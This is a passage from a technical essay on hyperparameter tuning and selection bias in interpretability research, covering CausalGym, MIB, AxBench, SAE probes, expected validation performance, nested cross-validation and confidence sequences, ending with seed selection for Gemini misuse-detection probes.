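Probes with an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero, scored lower than the unpenalised probe every time. This would make sense if the model spreads the information over many of the numbers in the activation.

Averaging several PCA components also lowered the scores. If only the first component carries the subject's number, averaging it with four others and rescaling to length 1 gives a direction that overlaps only partly with it. A swap along that direction moves the activation a fifth as far along the first component as a swap along the first component alone. The scores fell by only about half, so the later components probably carry some of the information too.

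Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), one of the untuned methods, scored about 0.1 on all three models, barely more than a random direction. LDA multiplies the difference in means by the inverse of a covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary within each class. A few hundred examples give a poor estimate of a large covariance matrix. The standard remedy is shrinkage, which blends the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix. At full shrinkage, LDA gives exactly the direction of the difference in means. A search that included full shrinkage could not have scored below the difference in means on the development set, so LDA's poor result is at least partly a tuning failure.

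### Development scores and test scores

For the chosen settings, the scores on the two sets are very close. In each cell the development score comes first:

| Method | 14M | 31M | 70M |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 3.91 / 3.94 | 6.04 / 5.82 | 7.55 / 7.60 |
| Probe | 1.18 / 1.16 | 2.26 / 2.22 | 2.70 / 2.70 |
| PCA | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.86 / 0.83 | 1.18 / 1.16 |

The largest difference is under 4%. In the shared task on circuits, by contrast, most of the gain one team measured on the validation sets disappeared on the public test.

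There was little opportunity for selection bias here, because Arora and colleagues compared few settings, the differences between many of them were large, and each score is an average over 2,900 examples. For DAS, they used 0.005 for every model rather than choosing by highest score, because 0.01 showed no consistent advantage. On the 31M model, all three methods did slightly worse on the test set, which seems more likely to reflect a harder sample of sentences than selection bias.

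Both sets come from the same templates and word lists, so the close match does not show that the settings would work for other words or sentence patterns.

Arora and colleagues also tuned for the average over all tasks rather than for each task separately. With only 50 development pairs per task, separate tuning would mostly have fitted noise, but the shared setting may suit some tasks badly. On the 14M model, the probe beats the difference in means on average but scores 0.56 against 1.04 on one of the tasks with a misleading beginning. A stronger penalty would have moved the probe closer to the difference in means, which is the better direction on that task. Tuning once for each group of similar tasks would be a reasonable compromise.

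### Carrying settings over to larger models

The best penalty was 10 for the 14M model, 100 for the 31M and 1,000 for the 70M. Activations in these models have 128, 256 and 512 dimensions, so the best penalty rose tenfold each time the number of dimensions doubled. Arora and colleagues roughly extended this trend to choose two penalties to try on each larger model, from 10,000 and 100,000 on the 160M and 410M models up to 1 million and 10 million on the 6.9B.

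Three points are weak support for such a long extrapolation. On the two smallest models, the scores for penalties of 10 and 100 differ by only 0.03 and 0.04, about as much as the development and test scores differ for the same setting, so the true trend could easily be flatter. The 6.9B model has activations of 4,096 numbers, which is three doublings from the size of the 70M model's activations. If the best penalty tripled with each doubling, it would be 27,000 for the 6.9B model, far below both of the values tried. An error of that size could matter, although a tenfold error in the penalty on the 70M model lowers the score by only 5% to 12%.

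The cause may be the size of the activations rather than width. If all activations become ten times larger, the probe can make the same predictions with weights a tenth of the size, which makes the squared penalty a hundred times smaller. The penalty's strength must then be a hundred times greater to have the same effect. A model with larger activations therefore needs a higher penalty strength, even if nothing else differs. Dividing the activations by their typical length before fitting the probe removes this problem and makes a setting more likely to carry over.

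The smallest models are also poor choices for tuning because they fail many of the tasks. On 15 of the 29 tasks, the 14M model ranks the right answer above the wrong one less than 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These tasks count as much as the others in the average used to choose the settings.

DAS was trained with a learning rate of 0.005 throughout. Its test score rises from 3.94 on the 14M model to 10.74 on the 1B, then falls to 9.58 and 8.88 on the next two sizes. The larger models may really differ, or the learning rate may no longer suit them. Numerical precision may also matter, since Arora and colleagues loaded the models from 1B upwards at lower precision than the smaller ones. Trying three learning rates on a few tasks with one large model would take little compute and would help separate these explanations.

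Settings from one model family may not suit another either. Mueller and colleagues list CausalGym among the benchmarks that cover only specific tasks and models. A researcher who applies CausalGym's settings to a non-Pythia model should repeat at least a small search.

### Choosing the score to tune for

DAS trains directly on the model's output, so it might find a direction that forces the desired answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Arora and colleagues test for this with control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its ability to memorise arbitrary labels.

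CausalGym's version of the control task keeps the two classes of sentences but replaces their answers with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give". DAS learns a new direction for these words, but a probe's direction stays the same because the probe is trained only to distinguish the classes, which have not changed. Selectivity is the log odds-ratio on the real task minus the log odds-ratio on the control task.

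| Model | DAS, odds-ratio | Probe, odds-ratio | DAS, selectivity | Probe, selectivity | Difference in means, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 31M | 5.82 | 2.22 | 2.75 | 2.63 | 2.03 |
| 70M | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 |
| 160M | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
| 410M | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.96 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
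| 1.4B | 9.58 | 3.48 | 2.99 | 4.08 | 3.21 |
| 2.8B | 8.88 | 3.72 | 2.57 | 4.15 | 3.31 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

DAS has by far the largest effect on every model. The probe is the most selective method from 160M upwards, where its score is the better of the results from two penalties. From 1.4B upwards, the difference in means is also more selective than DAS.

Scores on individual tasks show that a large effect can be misleading. In one task the model should continue with "ever" after a negated subject and with "never" otherwise. The 14M model gets 38% right. Copying the whole activation from source to base has an effect of only 0.10, so the model carries almost no usable information about the negation at any one place. DAS still scores 5.50, though it is unlikely to have found the model's mechanism for a task the model cannot do. DAS averages 3.64 over the 15 tasks that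 the 14M model fails, not much less than its 4.26 on the other 14. The probe averages 0.61 on the failed tasks and 1.75 on the others. Arora and colleagues also found that DAS has an effect on a 1B model with random weights, before any training.

Tuning for the highest log odds-ratio favours the settings that make DAS best at forcing answers. Nobody has shown that a learning rate of 0.005 is also best for selectivity.

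Selectivity also has a flaw, because the arbitrary words are not always neutral. On the 14M model, the probe scores 3.15 on the task with the author and the senators, but its selectivity is 4.66. Selectivity subtracts the control score, so it can exceed the task score only if the control score is negative somewhere, meaning that the intervention moved the model towards the wrong word of the two. This could happen because "give" fits a plural subject and "dog" doesn't. If so, part of the probe's selectivity comes from the arbitrary choice of words.

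Running each control task twice, with the two words swapped the second time, would fix this. Swapping the words reverses the sign of the log odds-ratio. A probe's direction stays the same, so its two control scores cancel and its selectivity equals its ordinary score. If DAS's selectivity did not change, the probe would still lead on five of the six models from 160M upwards, though by a smaller margin. The main conclusion therefore seems fairly safe.

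In *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods*, Canby and colleagues (2024) found a related trade-off between completeness and selectivity. Completeness is how fully an intervention changes the intended property. They use "selectivity" in a different sense, to mean how well the intervention leaves other properties alone. No leading method did well on both. Tuning for completeness alone will tend to favor settings that also disturb other properties.

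Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need a similar control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe what activated each of 100 features, then measured how well the descriptions identified active tokens. In many settings the random copies scored about as well as the trained models. A researcher who chose an SAE's dictionary size by this score could end up improving features unrelated to what the model learned. Heap and colleagues recommend random baselines as a routine check. Another of their measures did distinguish the trained models from the random copies. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random copies they mostly remained tied to one or a few.

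A probe can also be tuned for either accuracy or causal effect. Accuracy is the right target if the probe is meant to detect a property, for example to raise an alarm, but it is a poor guide to which direction the model uses. On easy tasks, many penalties give nearly perfect accuracy, so accuracy cannot separate them, while the log odds-ratio on the 70M model ranges from 1.72 without a penalty to 2.70 with the best one. Choosing the penalty by causal effect uses a little information about the model's output, but much less than DAS, which trains on it.

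### What to search, and how much

| Method | Settings that need a search | What CausalGym tried on each small model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Type and strength of penalty, constant term, scaling of activations | 22 combinations |
| DAS | Learning rate, number of steps, number of dimensions | 3 learning rates |
| PCA | Which components to use | 5 options |
| LDA | Shrinkage | None |
| Steering | Strength, layer, token positions | Not included |

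Steering adds a fixed vector a to the activations h while the model generates text, so that h becomes h + αa. The researcher must choose the strength α, whereas in an interchange intervention the source sentence determines the size of the change. Steering has no effect if α is too small, and the text becomes incoherent if α is too large. The development score should therefore combine the intended effect with a measure of ordinary text quality, because otherwise the search will always select a larger α.

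It is hard to give every method the same budget. Fitting a probe to stored activations takes very little computing, while DAS has to run the language model forwards and backwards at every step, so the two can't have both the same number of settings and the same computing time. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Show Your Work* that even an equal number of settings may be unfair, because the methods have different ranges to search and researchers already know good ranges for the popular ones.

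When two methods have unequal tuning budgets and the one with the smaller budget wins, tuning it further will not change the conclusion. If the one with the larger budget wins, the reason may be the method, the budget or both. In CausalGym, DAS won on the log odds-ratio with three settings against the probe's 22, so the difference in tuning budgets does not undermine that result. LDA lost without any tuning, so its rank is weak evidence of how good the method is.

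A much larger study outside interpretability shows how much tuning can change a ranking. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, compared ten algorithms that learn to control robots and play games from recorded data. On the 49 datasets they could use for the comparison, the tuned versions did far better than runs with the published settings, and IQL overtook BCQ, another standard algorithm. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, often comes near the bottom of published rankings but became much more competitive after tuning.

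Omi and colleagues also checked whether their search ranges were wide enough. Runs with a setting near the edge of its range were about as common among the best tenth of runs as among all runs. By this check, CausalGym's search range for DAS may have been too narrow, since the highest learning rate it tried performed best on two of three models.

### Expected validation performance

Instead of one budget, researchers can report the result for every budget up to the one they used. Dodge and colleagues' 2019 paper calls this expected validation performance: the best development score that a researcher should expect after trying n settings at random. It needs no extra runs, because the scores from a single search are enough. Sort the N scores from lowest (v₁) to highest (v_N). The estimate is

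E(n) = Σ vᵢ [ (i/N)ⁿ − ((i−1)/N)ⁿ ]

The best of n random draws is no higher than vᵢ if all n draws come from the i lowest scores, which happens with probability (i/N)ⁿ. Subtracting ((i−1)/N)ⁿ gives the probability that the best draw is exactly vᵢ.

CausalGym's search was a hand-made grid, but it can serve as an illustration. Suppose a researcher picks n of the 22 probe settings for the 70M model at random. The formula gives:

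| Settings tried | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score | 1.28 | 1.76 | 2.02 | 2.18 | 2.50 |

The difference in means scores 2.12 without any search. On average, the probe beats it only if the researcher tries four or more settings. That threshold depends heavily on the search range. Twelve of the 22 settings include an L1 penalty, and they all do badly. If the researcher considered only the five L2 penalties with a constant term, a single random try would average 2.32.

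Dodge and colleagues compared text classifiers and found that the better method could change with the number of settings tried. Logistic regression did better than a convolutional neural network with fewer than ten tries, but worse with more. In 50 papers they checked from a major 2018 conference on language processing, 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported how many settings were tried and 8% the range searched. Without this information, a reader cannot tell how much of a method's lead came from the search.

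Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is too low on average, because it allows the same setting to be drawn twice, which wastes a draw. Their unbiased version replaces (i/N)ⁿ with the share of all groups of n different settings whose scores are all among the i lowest. In the example, this raises the estimate for four tries from 2.18 to 2.22, and for all 22 tries from 2.63 to 2.70, the best score in the search.

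Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, tested whether the original formula or the unbiased version is better for comparing methods. They ran two text classifiers with 100 random settings each, then repeatedly drew 15 to 30 of the results and checked which classifier looked better under each formula. The unbiased version gave the wrong answer more often because it varies more from sample to sample, so they recommend the original formula.

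A curve from a few dozen tries is uncertain, and the bootstrap does not measure this uncertainty well. In simulations by Tang and colleagues with budgets of 20 tries, bootstrap intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time. The curve depends mostly on the highest scores, and a bootstrap sample can never contain a score higher than the best one observed.

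Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, show how serious this can be by comparing two kinds of neural network on the same task, using two samples of 25 tries each. One network eventually overtook the other in only one of the samples. Lourie and colleagues derive confidence bands for the whole curve, using the fact that if one try scores at most y with probability F(y), the best of k independent tries does so with probability F(y)ᵏ. They plot the median instead of the mean and count the evidence as strong only where the bands of two methods do not overlap. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) uses the same relation to work out how random search progresses as it nears the best settings.

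All of these formulas assume that the tries are independent, so they do not apply directly to Bayesian optimisation or to a researcher who looks at each result before choosing the next setting. They also describe the score on the development set, where the expected maximum can only rise with more tries, though performance on new data may fall. In *Beyond Foundation Models*, a study of hyperparameter search for data tables (2026), the mean score peaked at 0.50 to 0.53 after 500 to 750 random settings, then fell to between 0.49 and 0.51 at 4,000 because the larger search overfitted the validation data.

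## Keeping selection out of the reported score

The size of the selection bias in a winning score depends on how many options the researchers compared, how noisy the scores are and whether the options tend to fail on the same examples. Readers can often estimate this bias from the details in a paper, and researchers can usually avoid it with little extra effort.

### The size of the bias

Suppose K options are equally good, and each measured score is the true score plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The winner is then just the option with the luckiest error. With two options, the higher score equals their average plus half the gap between them. The gap is 2σ/√π on average, so the winner's score is too high by σ/√π, or 0.56σ. For more options, numerical integration gives the expected excess:

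| Options compared (K) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 12 | 36 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess, in units of σ | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.63 | 2.12 | 2.51 |

If probes on the 12 layers of GPT-2 small each have a true accuracy of 80% and are tested on 100 sentences, each score has a standard error of four percentage points. The highest-scoring layer should then score about 1.63 standard errors, or 6.5 points, too high, and a paper that reported only this layer would give an accuracy of about 86.5%. The excess would be 2.1 points with 1,000 test sentences and 0.7 with 10,000.

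This calculation treats the layers as independent, but they are not. Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so neighbouring layers hold similar activations and their probes tend to fail on the same sentences. If the test sentences happen to be hard, all 12 scores fall together, and this shared error does not add to the excess from choosing the highest score. When the errors of any two layers have correlation ρ, the excess is √(1 − ρ) times the value in the table. A correlation of 0.75 halves it to 3.3 points.

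Researchers can estimate the bias without knowing ρ. Let q be the share of test sentences on which exactly one of two layers' probes is right. For equally accurate layers and n test sentences, the bias is about e√(q/(2n)), where e is the value from the table. With 12 probes and 100 sentences, the bias is about 3.6 points if q is 10% for each pair of probes and 2.3 points if q is 4%.

Luck also matters less when the options truly differ. If one of two options is better by twice the standard error of the difference between their scores, the inflation in the winner's score is 14% of what it would be if the options were equally good. At three standard errors, it is 1%. The values in the table are therefore a rough upper limit.

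### Best regions and best layers in published scores

CausalGym's main score uses only the region with the largest effect at each layer, and Arora and colleagues pick that region on the same 100 test examples they use to compute the score. This biases the score upward at every layer and on every task, so averaging over layers and tasks reduces the noise but not the bias.

The bias should be small wherever one region clearly has the largest effect. In a task about "any" on the 1B model, the information about negation moves from the word "that" in early layers to the auxiliary verb in middle layers and the main verb in later ones. A region that holds nearly all the information will be selected on any sample of sentences. In layers where the information is passing from one region to another, which of the two is selected can depend on chance.

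Random directions give a rough idea of how much selection inflates the score. They have no connection to the real answers or to the arbitrary words of the control task, so their selectivity at any fixed region should be close to zero on average. But their reported selectivity is positive on all nine models, between 0.01 and 0.08, mostly because it comes from the region where selectivity happens to be highest. This is much smaller than the scores of DAS and the probe, though methods with larger effects probably have larger errors too.

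CausalGym scores every method by its maximum over the same regions, so most of its rankings are fair. DAS may benefit slightly more than the others from taking the maximum, because its random starting vector adds luck at each region. This could not explain its large lead on the log odds-ratio, but it could easily decide a comparison as close as selectivity on the 70M model, where DAS leads the probe by 0.01.

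On models above 70M, CausalGym's results table reports the better of two probes with different penalties, which gives the probe an advantage of its own. Arora and colleagues do not say which examples they used to choose between the two. Even if they used the test examples, the effect would be small. On the three smallest models, the development and test scores for the same setting typically differ by about 2%, which implies that a single score has a standard error of about 1.4%. Choosing the better of two would then add at most 0.8%, or about 0.03 to a score of 3.5. The probe leads the difference in means by at least 0.42 on every model above 70M.

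In MIB's evaluation of DAS and similar methods, Mueller and colleagues try a few token positions at each layer for most tasks and keep the best. They then report both the mean over layers and the best single layer. For indirect object identification, they largely avoid this search by testing only attention heads that earlier work had found in GPT-2 small.

The two summaries can rank methods in opposite orders. The following scores are for the variable that holds the answer to an easy science question in Gemma-2, a model with two billion parameters:

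| Method | Mean over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 | 94 |
| Learned selection of single numbers in the activation | 82 | 99 |
| Learned selection of SAE features | 70 | 89 |
| Copying the whole activation | 63 | 100 |

A method can get a perfect maximum score across layers without isolating the variable, which is a bigger problem than the chance that one layer scores well by luck. At the last token of the last layer, the activation already determines the model's answer, so copying all of it always transfers the answer. A high mean across layers requires a method to isolate the variable throughout the network, so the mean is the more informative score.

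The mean is also less exposed to selection bias because it involves only a choice between a few positions, whereas the best-layer score also involves a choice among 26 layers. If the true score were 80% at every layer and errors were independent, choosing the best layer would inflate the score by up to 2.3 points on the 1,188 easy science questions in the public test set, and by up to 11 points on the 50 multiple-choice questions. MIB's private test removes the bias from both choices if a team fixes its layer and position before submitting.

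### When a maximum distorts a comparison

An inflated score does no harm to a ranking if every method is inflated by the same amount. Whether that holds depends on what a paper compares:

| Comparison | Effect of reporting the best test score |
|---|---|
| Two methods with the same layers, the same sentences and similar noise | Raises both about equally, so the ranking stays fair |
| A noisy method and a stable one | Favours the noisy one |
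| The best of several layers and a layer fixed in advance | Favours the best of several |
| A 36-layer model and a 12-layer model | Favours the deeper model, by two points with 100 sentences and 80% accuracy |
| The best of 12 layers and chance | Makes a useless probe score 58% instead of 50% on 100 sentences |

The last two rows assume independent layers, so the real distortions are usually smaller. A good control for the last row is to fit probes to arbitrary labels at all 12 layers and compare the best of their scores with the best score from the original probes.

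### Choosing on one set and scoring on another

The simplest remedy is to choose the layer, position and steering strength on the development set, like any other hyperparameter, and to compute the headline test score only for that choice. Every baseline, including random directions and control tasks, needs the same treatment.

A paper can still plot the test score of every layer to show where the information is. The main result should be the test score of the layer that scored highest on the development set, even if another layer has a higher test score.

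Some benchmarks have too few examples for a separate development set, so researchers split what they have. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) do this in *AxBench*, a benchmark of steering methods, to choose the steering strength. For each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, they steer the model on ten instructions at 14 strengths. A second language model gives each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero. The researchers use five of the instructions to choose the best strength for each method and concept, and report the score on the other five.

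Without the split, the bias could have been larger than some of the scores, such as the 0.165 that SAEs average on AxBench. If the overall scores of single responses have a standard deviation of 0.4, the mean over five responses has a standard error of 0.18. The highest-scoring of 14 equally good strengths would then look about 0.3 too good if their errors were independent.

Even with the split, a strength chosen on five instructions will often not be the best one, which lowers the true performance of the steering methods. Prompting has no strength to choose, so it is unaffected. It averages 0.894, and better-chosen strengths seem unlikely to close the gap between the steering methods and prompting. Wu and colleagues could have made the scores more precise by swapping the two halves and averaging the results. This would have taken almost no extra computation, since they had already generated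 responses to all ten instructions at every strength.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, extend this idea in a reply to AxBench. They generate responses to 20 instructions at 20 strengths for each SAE feature. They divide the instructions into four parts, choose the strength on three and score it on the fourth, and repeat ten times with different divisions. Each choice uses 15 instructions instead of five, and every instruction contributes to the score. They also keep one of their two layers and four of their 11 data sources out of all tuning, which protects against bias from the many small decisions they made by hand while developing the method.

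Jørgensen and Hansen's SAE features steer Gemma-2 almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, though not as well as prompting. It is less clear why they improve on the SAE results in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen say AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues write that they chose it for every concept. If Wu and colleagues are right, choosing a strength for each feature does not explain the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen also selected different features and took their labels from tags on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Prompting also scored higher with these labels, so part of the improvement probably comes from concepts that are easier to express.

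### Nested cross-validation

Ordinary cross-validation does not remove selection bias if researchers use it to compare options and then report the winner's score. Nested cross-validation adds a second loop:

1. Divide the examples into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Run a separate cross-validation on the other four folds for every option, and pick the best.
3. Refit that option on all four folds and score it on the fold that was set aside.
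4. Repeat for each outer fold and average the five scores.

The selected layer may differ between outer folds, so the average score measures the whole procedure, including layer selection, rather than any particular layer. With five outer folds, three inner folds and 12 layers, the procedure needs 5 × (12 × 3 + 1) = 185 fits. This takes little compute for a linear probe on stored activations but much more for DAS.

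Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, compared classifiers on standard datasets and found that overfitting during the choice of settings often had effects as large as the differences between the learning algorithms. This kind of bias is therefore worth the trouble of avoiding.

*The Confidence Manifold* reports the best layer for each of 11 models with 12 to 48 layers. It measures performance by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random correct answer a higher score than a random incorrect one. As a check, the study repeats the analysis for two models, choosing the layer and number of dimensions inside a nested cross-validation. It reports a bias of +0.005 for Qwen2-7B and −0.026 for GPT-2 Large, and calls both negligible.

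That is fair for the first model. For the second, 0.026 is slightly more than the spread of 0.02 the study reports for its AUC of 0.84. Choosing the best option can only raise a score on average. The two differences have opposite signs, so at least one must come from something else, such as how the examples were split into folds. The check rules out a large selection bias but is too noisy to measure a small one.

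### Adding a method to a pool

Researchers can also test whether a new method would help someone who already has the existing ones. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) do this for SAE probes in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, calling the procedure a "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they choose the method with the best validation score from a pool of existing methods and record its test score. They then add SAE probes to the pool, choose again, and check whether the average test score rises.

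If researchers chose a method by test score instead of validation score, adding methods to the pool could never lower the reported score, because the maximum of a longer list is at least as high. Even adding a worthless method would appear to help a little. When researchers choose by validation score, a worthless method sometimes wins by luck and lowers the test score.

The pool contained five standard classifiers, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network, with ten settings for each. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 dictionary entries whose average activation differed most between the two classes. Across 113 datasets with activations from Gemma-2-9B, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14, but adding SAE probes to the pool slightly lowered the average test AUC. When training data were scarce or one class was rare, SAE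 probes had the best validation score on up to 40 datasets, but adding them still did not improve the average test AUC.

Two choices behind this result did not follow the same rule. Kantamneni and colleagues chose which SAEs to include by their average test AUC. This favours SAEs, but chance should have little effect on an average over 113 datasets, and the SAE probes still did not help. The researchers also ran all the experiments at layer 20, where the standard classifiers did best. This favours the standard classifiers, because a concept may correspond to a few SAE features at one layer and be spread over many at another.

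A reader made this objection in the comments on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post by lead authors Subhash and Josh, and suggested adding each method at a range of layers to the pool. Someone who replied agreed in principle but predicted that it would make little difference. The suggestion is good because researchers could then use the validation score to choose the layer as well as the method.

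The result of the pool test depends on which methods are already in the pool. Most of the SAE probes used only the last token of a text, and in a direct comparison they beat the standard classifiers on 2.2% of datasets. On a subset of 60 datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probes use the highest activation of each feature over all tokens, and the share rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they added a probe that used every token, with learned weights, to the standard classifiers and chose between the versions on both sides by validation score. Most of the apparent advantage had come from comparing a method that used the whole text with one that did not.

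The test also requires validation examples that resemble the test examples. Kantamneni and colleagues did not use this test when they added wrong labels to the training data or changed the test texts, for instance by translating them. Instead, they compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe chosen in advance.

### Many looks at one test set

Even if every researcher chooses settings on a development set, a public benchmark's test set slowly loses its independence, because researchers build on the methods that did well on it and abandon the rest. The table of expected excesses does not cover this, because it assumes that nobody designs an option using the scores of earlier ones.

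Learning from earlier scores can make the bias much larger. Suppose a test set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and somebody submits 100 lists of random answers. The best list will score about 54%. If the person then reverses every list that scored below 50%, the 100 lists will score about 51.3% on average. A majority vote of these lists on each question will score about 60% on this test set, but still 50% on any other.

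*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that resists such attacks. It shows a new score only if the submission beats the same person's previous best by more than a fixed step, and otherwise shows the previous best again. An attacker would then learn almost nothing from most of the random lists. An honest researcher does not learn about small improvements either, but on a small test set these are mostly noise.

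Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) offer a more general solution in *The Reusable Holdout*. Researchers never see the held-out data and send their questions to a program, which compares the results on the training and held-out data. If the two are close, the program returns the training result, which reveals little about the held-out examples. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. The held-out data therefore become less reliable mainly when researchers have overfitted the training data, and can support a great many questions in total.

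In practice, ordinary reuse of test sets has done less harm than this theory allows. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years, following the original instructions as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models kept nearly the same order, and those with higher scores on the old test sets lost less on the new ones. If years of selection had inflated the scores, the newest models' lead should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to slightly harder images.

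In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and final leaderboards of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. They too found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Correlated errors probably explain some of this. Image classifiers tend to fail on the same images, so a researcher who picks the best of many gains little from luck. Large test sets also help. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images and ImageNet has 50,000, so at 80% accuracy the standard errors are 0.4 and 0.2 points. On a test of 50 multiple-choice questions like MIB's, the standard error is 5.7 points, so the results from image benchmarks offer little reassurance for a test that small.

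### Watching a result as it comes in

Researchers who evaluate a circuit often look at the average score after a few hundred prompts and decide whether to continue. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is not valid when it is checked repeatedly in this way. If they check it at ten evenly spaced points, the probability that it misses the true value at least once is about 19%. Researchers who stop as soon as the result looks good are selecting a favourable moment to report.

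Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, replaces such intervals with confidence sequences, which contain the true value at all sample sizes at once with a probability of at least 95%. The simplest version divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the sample sizes. At sample size n, it allows an error probability of δₙ = 6 × 0.05/(π²n²), and these probabilities add up to 0.05. For scores between 0 and 1, the interval extends on each side of the average by

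√( log(2/δₙ) / (2n) )

With 2,000 prompts this is 0.070. If the sample size is fixed in advance and we look only once, the same kind of interval extends 0.030, so being able to look at any time more than doubles the width.

A second version of the interval is much narrower when the scores vary little. For each possible value m of the true average, a hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that m is wrong. If m is right, the bets are fair, and the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The interval consists of all values m against which the gambler has not yet reached 20 units. When the scores are nearly constant, the gambler quickly reaches 20 units against wrong values, so the interval excludes them.

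Asiaee applied both versions to circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The experiment changed the prompt, restored the original activations of the circuit's attention heads, and scored the circuit by the share of the model's normal preference for the right name that returned. Circuits of 3 to 13 heads averaged between 0.959 and 0.972. The betting version needed at most 118 prompts to establish that a circuit's true average was at least 0.90. The simpler version needed nearly 1,900 or more, and 2,000 were too few for the two smallest circuits.

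After 2,000 prompts, the betting intervals extend about 0.005 on each side. This is narrow enough to separate the seven-head circuit, at 0.959, from the 13-head circuit, at 0.972. The circuits with nine and 11 heads scored 0.970 and 0.971, so the data give no good reason to prefer the largest circuit to either of them.

In 500 simulated runs for each setup, with checks after every ten samples, both versions contained the true value at least as often as their stated rate. They also remain valid when researchers concentrate on interventions that are likely to fail, provided each result is weighted to restore the original mix. In a test on pruned versions of a digit classifier, the median run needed 3,800 samples to establish that a good one was good when earlier failures guided the sampling, compared with 1,217 when they did not.

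Confidence sequences do not remove the bias from choosing the best of several candidates. Asiaee recommends dividing the permitted error probability equally among the candidates, so that each of 12 circuits gets 0.05/12. With 2,000 prompts, this widens the simpler interval only from 0.070 to 0.074 on each side, and all 12 intervals, including the winner's, then hold simultaneously with at least 95% probability. The winner's average is still too high, so a paper should report the interval with it.

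The guarantee also assumes that every prompt is a new draw and that the circuit stays the same throughout. If a researcher changes the circuit after seeing some results, the prompts used so far cannot count towards the new one.

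## Running probes with several seeds

A researcher who trains the same probe with ten seeds gets ten scores and has to turn them into one result. There are two sound ways to do this, each suited to a different question.

### The seed as noise or as a setting

Averaging the ten test scores treats the seed as noise. The average estimates how well the probe will do when trained once with an arbitrary seed. It is the right number for comparing two probe designs or two layers, because that comparison should not depend on which seeds happened to produce high scores.

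A researcher can also treat the seed as a hyperparameter by training ten probes, keeping the one that does best on the development set, and reporting only that probe's test score. This score estimates how well the chosen probe will do on new examples. That matters to anyone who will use the probe, for instance to monitor a language model, because the monitor will be one fixed set of weights.

Reporting the highest of the ten test scores answers neither question. Suppose the probes from different seeds have true accuracies that average 80% with a standard deviation of one point. The development and test sets each add an independent error with a standard deviation of two points. On average, the researcher would report:

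| Reported result | Ten seeds | 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean test score | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Test score of the probe that did best on the development set | 80.7 | 81.1 |
| Highest test score | 83.4 | 85.6 |

The probe with the highest of ten test scores has a true accuracy of about 80.7%, so its reported score is 2.7 points too high. Going from ten seeds to 100 raises the accuracy of the probe chosen on the development set by 0.4 points, but raises the highest test score by 2.2 points. Real probes of the same design share many errors, which makes these differences smaller.

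Treating the seed as a setting is fair only if every competing design and every control task gets the same number of seeds, and if the seed affects only the probe's training. If the seed also decides which examples go into the test set, choosing the best seed partly means choosing the easiest test set.

### One hundred seeds on Gemini 2.5 Flash

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) treated the seed as a setting when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe designs differ mainly in how they combine information from a prompt's tokens. The simplest averages a linear score over all tokens, while others learn how to weight the tokens or take the highest score in any short stretch of text.

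For each design, they trained 100 probes from different initial weights. Every training step used all the training examples at once, so the order of the examples could not vary. They kept the probe with the lowest validation loss and reported its test loss. Loss here is a weighted average of error rates that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

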